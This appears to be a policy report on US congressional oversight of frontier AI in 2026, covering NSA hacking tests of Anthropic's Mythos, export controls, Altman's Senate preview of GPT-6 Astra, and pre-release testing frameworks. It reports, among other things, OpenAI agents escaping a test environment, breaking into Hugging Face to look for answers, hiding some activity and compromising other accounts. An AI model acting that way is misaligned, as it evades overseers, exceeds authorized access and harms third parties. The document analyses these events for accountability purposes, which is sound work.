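A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a method of using it to make the software do something its owner forbids. An attacker needs both. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a break-in, because the flawed program is hard to reach or other defenses stop the attacker.

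If Mythos only found vulnerabilities, the most urgent task is to repair them. Agencies would need more people to check and fix flaws, and defenders would need access to the best models. If Mythos broke into almost every classified system within hours, repairs would probably come too slowly. The government would then have a much stronger reason to test similar models before release and to limit who can use them while it strengthens its networks.

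The government generally keeps classified networks apart from the public internet, so an outside hacker would first have to get in. If the testers gave Mythos a connection inside the network, the result is better evidence of the danger from a disloyal employee or a spy than from a criminal abroad.

Warner's own proposal for mandatory testing depends less on the dispute over whether Mythos found the flaws or exploited them. Under either version, a privately developed model exposed weaknesses in some of the country's most secret systems, and the government learned of them because the developer cooperated. Opponents can reply that the voluntary arrangement therefore worked. Warner's answer, that the next developer might not cooperate, is persuasive either way.

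Warner's statement was also conflated with a different policy. On June 12, the day after he spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and Fable 5 (a more limited version that Anthropic had released to the public on June 9). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Tom's Hardware presented the NSA test as helping to explain the ban.

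The ban may be connected to the NSA's tests, but the evidence is weak. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner had heard Rudd's account himself, yet the letter does not link the ban to the NSA's tests.

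The ban did affect the NSA. Two people told Defense One that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, though one thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Joshi's source said the NSA's red teams had lost all access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

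### What the public evidence shows

The research group Epoch AI published a review of Mythos, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), on the same day Warner spoke. The review treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills and reaches different conclusions about each.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standardized tests, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI called this a major advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend.

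The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

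The official confirmed Warner's claim that Mythos found flaws within hours, but this is the part of his account for which Mythos may have mattered least. An older model with the same access and budget might have found many of the same flaws. The disputed part concerns the skill in which Mythos improved most. That makes Warner's version more plausible than it would be for an earlier model, but benchmark scores cannot show what happened on the NSA's networks.

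The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, came closer to testing a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure that Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Classified networks are presumably well defended, so the British results do not establish whether Mythos could attack them either.

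Security experts also questioned whether Mythos was exceptional. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, published on June 14. More than 100 people signed it, and nearly 150 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". According to SC Media, they said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had similar capabilities.

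The signatories were asking the government to lift the export controls, not assessing the NSA's tests. Many used AI models in their own security work, so they had relevant experience but also a reason to want access restored. Stamos is the chief product officer of Corridor, the security company whose chief executive had testified to the House subcommittee on June 4.

Their claim fits Epoch AI's findings about discovering flaws better than its findings about exploiting them. Epoch AI partly explains such disagreements by noting that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Still, if the signatories are even roughly right, restricting Mythos alone would achieve little, and requiring all developers of similar models to submit to testing would make more sense.

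### Why the public could not settle the dispute

The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, and the test results are secret. Outsiders do not know how many flaws the model exploited, whether anyone was defending the systems, how long a human team would have taken, or whether the testers used live networks. Virtual Uncle says the testers used replicas but cites no evidence.

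It is also uncertain which version of the model Rudd described, because Warner did not give the date of the briefing at the hearing. If he was recalling the briefing he had mentioned by mid-May, Rudd must have been describing Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had not yet released Mythos 5.

Much of this secrecy is easy to defend. A list of flaws in classified networks would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service, and even the number of systems that failed could help it decide where to look. Secrecy about the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws is harder to defend, because an official explained it anonymously to a reporter. If that was safe, the NSA could have explained it on the record, and journalists and senators could then have held the agency to its answer.

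The agency could also have published results from a mock network, as the British institute did. That would have given the public some basis for judging Rudd's claim without revealing how secure the real networks were.

### What a briefing by an agency adds

The NSA can test a model on systems that the model's developer could not legally attack without permission. Anthropic showed the House committee an attack on what was presumably a mock bank, while Rudd could tell senators about the government's own networks.

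He also had no product to sell, and his news reflected badly on the NSA, which helps protect classified systems. His admission that a model quickly found weaknesses in them is therefore more credible than the same claim from a company that profits when people think its model is powerful.

But a dramatic result would help the NSA justify its continued access to Mythos, which it was using while the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off. The agency also breaks into foreign systems, so it may want a model that finds flaws for attack as well as defense. eWeek noted that it was unclear whether the administration had used Mythos for offensive operations. The anonymous official, on the other hand, may have wanted to play down the result, since the government would not want adversaries to believe that its classified systems had been breached within hours.

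Anthropic took part in the tests, and the official said they ran through the company's own access program, so they were not fully independent. A developer that disliked what an agency might find could refuse access, leaving senators with only the developer's account.

Secrecy also limits what a senator can do with a briefing. Warner used Rudd's finding to argue for a new law, but the other members of the Banking Committee could not examine it. After the official disputed Warner's version, Warner could not publish the results to defend it without risking discipline from the Senate.

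An unclassified reply from the administration would ease this problem. The five senators' August letter requested one within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators asked about the NSA's role in evaluating models, whether independent experts could take part, and how officials would distinguish fixable vulnerabilities from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. They did not ask for the results of the NSA's Mythos tests, so even a complete reply could have left out whether the model broke in.

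## OpenAI's preview of Astra for senators in July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to tell senators and the Trump administration about the company's next models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, presumably one of those models, on September 3. The visit came a week after the company disclosed that its models had broken into the software-sharing site Hugging Face. Altman said he discussed the break-in with senators "a little bit" but that it was not the focus of the meetings.

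### The meetings

OpenAI announced the trip on July 21, the day it disclosed the breach. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global public affairs, said part of the meetings would cover the new family of models and how they would affect work. Lehane expected "really interesting capabilities". He also argued for a national standard on AI and a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists.

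Altman was on Capitol Hill on July 29. Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* that he met Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee also expected to see him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Warner had invited Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and that Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

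These reports do not describe a demonstration, so the "preview" for senators may have been only a conversation. The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, gives a fuller description of what OpenAI planned to present at the White House. It said that Altman would talk about original scientific research and about teams of agents that carry out complex business tasks together. The main scientific example was the disproof of mathematician Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Altman may have told senators much the same, but no official or senator named in these reports has confirmed it.

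The Next Web reported that Altman would also press the White House for speedy approval of the new model, which federal officials were to review under a voluntary process. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that in early June he had urged Congress to reject compulsory approvals before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. A senator impressed by a model's scientific work might well become less willing to delay its release, so the preview could have been lobbying even if Altman described the model accurately.

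### Access for competitors and critics

Other large companies could reach policymakers too. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis was in Washington the week before Altman to promote a plan for an independent body that would vet AI models. Anthropic had shown Mythos to House members in May.

Smaller developers were in a weaker position. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for reviewing models, which left companies outside the process with little idea of how it worked. Critics also told OpenAI and Anthropic that the regulation the two companies supported could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. A private preview may add to the larger companies' advantage, because senators hear from the leading company how a rule would affect its next model but may never hear how it would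 affect a start-up.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing by critics of the industry for senators of both parties on September 16, seven weeks after Altman's visit and 13 days after Astra's release. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra were to speak for an hour, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

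Critics could also influence legislation. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on an unpublished bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. But outsiders who had never used Astra could not tell senators in July whether Altman's description of it was accurate or complete.

### What Congress could know, and when

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, and hid some of their activity. A basic account of this was available to any senator by July 29. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, raised the breach at an open hearing the week after the disclosure.

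Most of the detail came out after Altman's visit. On August 10, Casar (2026) and 28 other House Democrats sent Altman 23 questions. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent letters in September.

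| Date | What became public | Established or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reported a break-in and suspected an autonomous AI agent | Established; OpenAI later confirmed it |
| July 21 | OpenAI said its own models were responsible | Established by OpenAI's admission |
| July 28 | OpenAI said the models had also compromised accounts on other services | Established by OpenAI's admission |
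| July 29 | Altman met senators about upcoming models | Meetings with Warnock and Moreno established; Altman's own word that the breach was a minor topic |
| August 26 | OpenAI dated its agents' first unauthorized internet access to May 26; outside investigators described about 700 agents joining the attack | Established for the period that the investigators could examine |
| August 31 | OpenAI answered House Democrats in writing, without the logs they wanted | Established |
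| September 3 | The New York Times reported that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation | Limits on the investigators established; accounts of their extent differ |
| September 3 | OpenAI released Astra and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor | Established by OpenAI's admission |
| September 9 | Blumenthal relayed a claim that OpenAI knew of related activity by June | Alleged |
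| September 9 | Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" | Inquiry established; recklessness is Hawley's judgment |
| September 30 | METR's president testified at Hawley's hearing; Altman did not appear | Established; Hawley's word that Altman declined an invitation |

The most important gap on July 29 was the history of the breach, since a senator who relied on public statements would have thought the trouble began in July. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* summarizes the dates OpenAI gave four weeks later. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the company says its staff did not understand the implications. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests in July. Its security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected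 it to Hugging Face the next day.

### What OpenAI knew by June

The claim about June concerns a different discovery. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had learned of the posts by June and had cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal asked Altman when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites and why it had not disclosed this.

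OpenAI's report makes the claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it. If a team noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, some employees had seen an important warning sign two months before Altman met the senators, though they may not have known about the German website. No public evidence shows that Altman knew about the access or the website on July 29, when the company was still investigating. He may have left out the events of May because nobody had told him about them yet.

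OpenAI's handling of later warnings is harder to explain as a failure to understand one odd event. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) drew on the published reports and wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that tests had continued each time. Large companies get many automated alerts, so an alert does not prove that a manager read it. Hawley's inquiry could establish who saw these alerts and who allowed the tests to continue.

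### The limits on the outside investigation

METR and Redwood gave Congress its first detailed account from outside the company, but OpenAI controlled what they could examine. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed them data on only one week of the operation. Casar wrote that they had six days of supervised access and could investigate the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The two letters may describe different restrictions, or one lawmaker may have confused the time investigators spent with the period their data covered.

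On either account, the investigators could not study what happened in May or in the last days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Casar added that they did not have all of the models' output and could not rule out errors in the AI-assisted part of their analysis. METR listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The findings are therefore only weak evidence that nothing else happened, although they are good evidence of what happened in the period the investigators examined.

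OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the limits. Complete logs could reveal unfixed flaws in other companies' software, and limiting METR's access to six days allowed it to publish within about five weeks of the first disclosure. Neither reason would justify hiding that earlier incidents had occurred or how many there were. Axios reported that Hawley complained OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. Outsiders cannot judge whether the redactions protect security or the company's reputation without seeing the redacted passages.

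### Whether Astra was the model in the breach

OpenAI's statements suggest that the model Altman was to present to senators was not the one that broke into Hugging Face, which would make the breach much less relevant to the preview. The Next Web wrote in July that they were the same model. On July 28, however, OpenAI said that the unreleased model in the breach was a prototype it had never intended to release. Its August report described the main model involved as an internal research model, comparable in capability to one it had already released.

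Two models can still belong to the same family and share tendencies. Casar and the other House Democrats asked in their twentieth question whether the forthcoming models and those in the breach came from the same family and shared "the capabilities that produced this incident". Casar's second letter does not list this question among those OpenAI left unanswered, but it does not report an answer either.

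A senator at the July meetings could have asked the same question, which requires no technical training. The answer would have shown whether to treat the breach as a past accident or as evidence about the product being discussed.

### Written questions and OpenAI's replies

Omissions are easier to find in written answers than in a conversation. If Altman avoided a question in a private meeting, the public would probably never hear of it. When OpenAI replied to the House Democrats on August 31, Casar could compare the reply with the questions and list what was missing. The omissions included how often models had reached the internet without permission, whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident, and how it had classified the models' risk before the test.

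The reply contained some new commitments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI said its engineers were developing a way to shut AI systems down automatically. It also said it would monitor its agents' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. For much of the rest, OpenAI referred Casar to material it had already published, including a presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

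Letters, however, are slow and easy to ignore. The reply came a week after the deadline and three days before Astra's release, too late for follow-up questions to affect the launch. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote after the release. Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party and so could not issue subpoenas. Section 1001 probably does not cover answers to letters that members send on their own authority.

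Hawley's letter has more force because it opened a subcommittee investigation. It was dated September 9, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, and gave OpenAI until October 1 to respond. Besides answers to the 16 questions, Hawley asked for internal communications and documents about how OpenAI's leaders made their decisions, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Internal messages could show who learned what in May and June, which written answers drafted in September cannot reliably show. Section 1001 would probably cover false answers to Hawley's questions, but OpenAI could still decline to answer because the letter was not a subpoena.

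Other members of Congress made different requests. Ogles and Ramirez, who lead the House cybersecurity subcommittee for their parties, asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published, was about the breach itself. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). Van Hollen's proposal would most reduce Congress's dependence on the company, because the agencies could check its claims themselves.

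Several states also wrote to OpenAI on August 4, criticizing the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Next Web reported that 15 states had told the company to preserve evidence, and that 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation. Early on, an order to preserve evidence is more useful than detailed questions, because a company may routinely delete records before anyone knows which ones matter.

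Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on September 30. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal the agents had pursued. No outside investigator had been present when senators heard from Altman in July, so they never heard him and Painter respond to each other.

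Liu's account of the hearing mentions no reply from OpenAI to Blumenthal, whose deadline was September 24, or to Hawley, whose deadline was the following day. Documents may also emerge from a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed on September 29, since courts can order companies to produce evidence. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### OpenAI's defense

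OpenAI says it has been open about the breach. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told the Associated Press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what happened and how it was strengthening security. OpenAI's claim has a good deal of truth, since many of the facts that senators now use against the company, including the missed sign in May, come from that report.

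OpenAI also slowed Astra's release after the breach, according to Axios, and paused one kind of training on its most advanced models until it had improved security. TechSpot's *OpenAI is slowing down AI development after rogue agents incidents* reported an estimate that the extra monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had begun or when it would end. OpenAI reported that the safeguards in its public products made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That offers limited reassurance about internal tests, where OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

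On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Even under such a rule, OpenAI might have sent nothing in May if the duty began only when staff recognized that an event was serious. If any unauthorized internet access required a notice, legislators or an agency could have known about the problem two months before Altman's visit.

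### Did the preview warn senators or distract them?

The main argument that the preview gave useful warning is its timing. Senators who met Altman on July 29 had five weeks before Astra's release, while officials had only a few days after OpenAI previewed its deep research tool in January 2025. Five weeks is enough to question an agency or write to the company, even though Congress usually spends most of August away from Washington. But Lehane had already announced publicly that new models were coming, so the private meetings added to that warning only if they told senators something more specific.

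Two facts about Astra would have been especially useful to the senators. OpenAI rated it as the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability on the company's own scale, and acknowledged in its safety report that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither fact appears in Lehane's description of the meetings or in Altman's reported remarks that day. Altman may have mentioned them in private, or OpenAI may not have finished the relevant tests by then. The public learned of the hacking risk shortly before the release, when *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI would restrict those features.

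The later inquiries offer little sign that the meetings helped. Ogles, Ramirez, Casar and Blumenthal support their letters with company statements, news reports and independent research, and do not cite anything Altman told senators in private. Reuters did not name Blumenthal or Hawley among those who met Altman. Warnock, Moreno or Warner could have used the information in ways that left no public trace, such as a call to an agency, but so far the only evidence that the meetings gave useful warning is their timing.

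The opposite reading is that OpenAI used the visit to turn attention from the breach to the product. Altman's account partly supports this, since he said the breach was not the focus of the meetings. On the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, Lehane had emphasized how the models would affect work. If Altman had wanted senators to understand the breach, he could have made it the main subject, as Ogles and Ramirez asked OpenAI to do two days later.

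There is much less evidence that OpenAI intended to distract anyone. Planning a visit to the White House and Congress takes time, so the company may well have chosen the subject before its security staff connected the breach to its models on July 20. It also expanded its public disclosure the day before the Senate meetings. Altman said he had been in "a lot of meetings" about the breach, which suggests he discussed it more fully elsewhere. The same day, he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition for tools that could deliberately slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A company that wanted to talk only about its product would probably not have brought up the petition.

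If OpenAI meant to distract Congress, it failed. Members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" within days of the disclosure, and the number of inquiries grew through August and September. But members lacked information. When senators met Altman, at least one OpenAI team had known for two months about an earlier escape onto the internet, yet by his account they spent most of the time on other things. Whatever OpenAI intended, both sides can be criticized for how they used the meetings. The senators, particularly Warner, who had issued the invitation, could have insisted on discussing the breach.

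On September 2, the day before the release, Altman told Axios "Take our word for it" and said that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. In July, the senators had little choice but to take his word. They could now clear up part of the dispute by saying whether Altman told them about the events of May, and whether he described Astra's hacking ability or the difficulty of monitoring it.

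## Government testing before release and what Congress is told about it

Senators who doubt a developer's description of an unreleased model could ask government testers what they found. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. Neither country requires its testers to report the results to legislators. In June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA the leading role in judging the most capable models, through a largely secret process. Several developers have since learned more about the rules of that process than members of Congress appear to know.

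### The agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

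The announcement set no minimum testing time, did not define a major model, and did not explain what kind of access testers would get, which affects how much they can learn. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product mainly sees how well the safeguards work. The tester needs a version without safeguards to measure what the model could do for someone who got around them.

The announcement did not settle who owns the results either. In general, a developer owns its model and its own test records, while federal testers' notes and measurements are government records. The government still can't publish everything in them, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authorization.

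The American and British institutes published joint reports on two early pre-release tests, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and one of OpenAI's o1, released that December. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model did, and the o1 report about two weeks after. The developers received the findings before release, while they could still change the models, but legislators could read them only after the public was already using the models.

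Developers can decline government testing because no federal statute requires them to submit a model, though several bills would. More developers have joined, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Committees that oversee the Commerce Department can ask CAISI for its results on any of these companies' models, but they first have to know that a test took place.

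### British testing and Parliament

British testing is also voluntary. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand a model. The government later signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on wider cooperation.

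Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's work, and a committee can call its officials to give evidence, but no law requires the institute to send Parliament its test results. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned that some developers had not given the institute access before release. It asked the next government to name any that had refused, which suggests the committee did not know which companies they were.

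UK AISI chooses to publish some results, and these are useful outside Britain too. Its report on Mythos Preview gave members of Congress a success rate, which they could not get from a single live demonstration.

### Fewer public reports from CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025 and focused it more on AI's commercial potential, though it continued to test models for safety and security, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). A year later it stopped publishing its reviews. Administration officials had told it to pause publication while they put Trump's new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

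There is a reasonable argument for some kind of pause. Under the order, the level of hacking ability at which a model needs special treatment is secret. If CAISI published hacking scores for ten models and the public later learned which of them the government had singled out, anyone could work out roughly what that level was. This is a reason to hold back hacking scores, but not reports on other subjects, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons or how easily users can get around its safeguards.

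CAISI can still brief a committee in private during the pause. The pause mostly affects members who do not sit on the committees that oversee the Commerce Department, because they depended on what CAISI published.

On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

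A change in who supervises the testers matters more than the name of their center. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, described a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An informal arrangement is also hard for Congress to oversee, because committees usually learn who directs an agency's work from statutes, budgets and organization charts, and this one may not appear in any of them.

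### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The section on unreleased models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. It works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
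2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.
4. A developer that volunteers gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
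5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the third step, "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. Either way, the decision belongs to an intelligence agency, whose officials can classify their own findings. Commerce is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

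The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than the public release date that press accounts often use. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could get it at the start of September, two months before the public. Senators would then have more warning than they had before OpenAI released Astra, if someone told them. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

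The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not cross a threshold based on them. The order also forbids reading this section as authority to require a license or permit.

The order says officials may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It has no similar provision for Congress and doesn't require officials to report to it. Presidents often leave reporting duties out of their orders, and this one doesn't prevent officials from briefing legislators. But a senator who wants to know how a model scored must rely on the general powers of Congress, while the model's developer can cite the order.

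The Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short guide for members of Congress, on July 9, 2026. By then the administration had used a different power to take two models off the market.

### The directive of June 12

The Commerce Department's order cutting off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over the administration's AI rules filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power. The order relied on an export-control power that, the group says, officials had never used to control access to an AI model.

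At the time, the department did not disclose its security concern, which was reportedly a narrow jailbreak. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators complained that the department and Anthropic had then spent 18 days negotiating "outside of public view".

The department may have had good reason to act quickly, since a jailbreak can spread online within hours. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, so there was probably something to fix. It is harder to explain why the directive applied only to foreigners, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Most likely, the department used the power it already had under export-control law, which deals with transfers to foreign nationals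 and was not designed for this problem.

The directive also made the voluntary process look less voluntary. The two are legally separate. The June 2 order ruled out using its section on unreleased models to create a license, but it did not limit the export-control laws. Still, developers deciding whether to submit their next model to the government knew that the Commerce Department could shut a model down in an afternoon. On June 18, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a policy built from interventions in individual companies, with few published standards, while Congress was stalled on the subject. Eight days later, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, without any public order.

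### How the framework stayed private

The voluntary framework in steps four and five was due by August 1. On August 3, a White House official said it had been finished on time but would not describe it. The official told Axios that even if documents were unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. OpenAI had therefore probably read a version of the rules for reviewing its next model when Sam Altman met senators in late July, but there is no sign that the senators had.

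Administration staff went over the framework with companies on August 4. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) also listed Google. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

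Some of the contents leaked the same day. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that a covered model is one that is closed (its developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, which stays in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.

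Two of the leaked details would help a legislator judge whether the framework protects the public. The first is that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove, as House members saw in April. Mitchell reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This helps because testers examine nearly the same model that the public will get. But OpenAI has said that the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach was a prototype it never meant to release, so a review of nearly finished products would not have covered it. This gap matters to anyone relying on the framework to catch dangerous behavior inside a developer, and members of Congress could learn of it only from a leak.

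The secrecy may even have worked against the administration's goal. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers and those that release open models worried that a few dominant companies were shaping rules that would entrench their own position. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework, so those companies may have had less need to see it, but they still had an interest in knowing how much more advanced a model would have to be to be covered.

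### The senators' letter

Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on August 3, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They asked nine questions, set a 30-day deadline for answers, and published the letter on August 4.

Several of the senators' questions were basic, such as which agencies and officials decide whether a model is too risky, what standards they use, what law allows them to restrict a model, and how a company can challenge a decision. Warner, whom the head of the NSA had briefed on Mythos, has better access to classified information than almost any other senator. He may have known some of the answers and wanted them made public. But if even he did not know who made these decisions, he had learned little from a briefing on what a model can do about how the government would respond.

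In their seventh question, the senators asked how officials record requests, made "formally or informally", for changes to a model. The question covered cases where officials raise the prospect of export controls if the company refuses. If an official asks for a change by phone and the company agrees, there may be no document for Congress to demand later, and only the official and the company will know that the official requested it.

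The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, and offered to receive some of the answers in classified form. Their main argument was that customers at home and abroad may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict when the government will cut off an American one. They also argued that officials must keep Congress "fully apprised" when they use powers that Congress has delegated to them, such as export controls.

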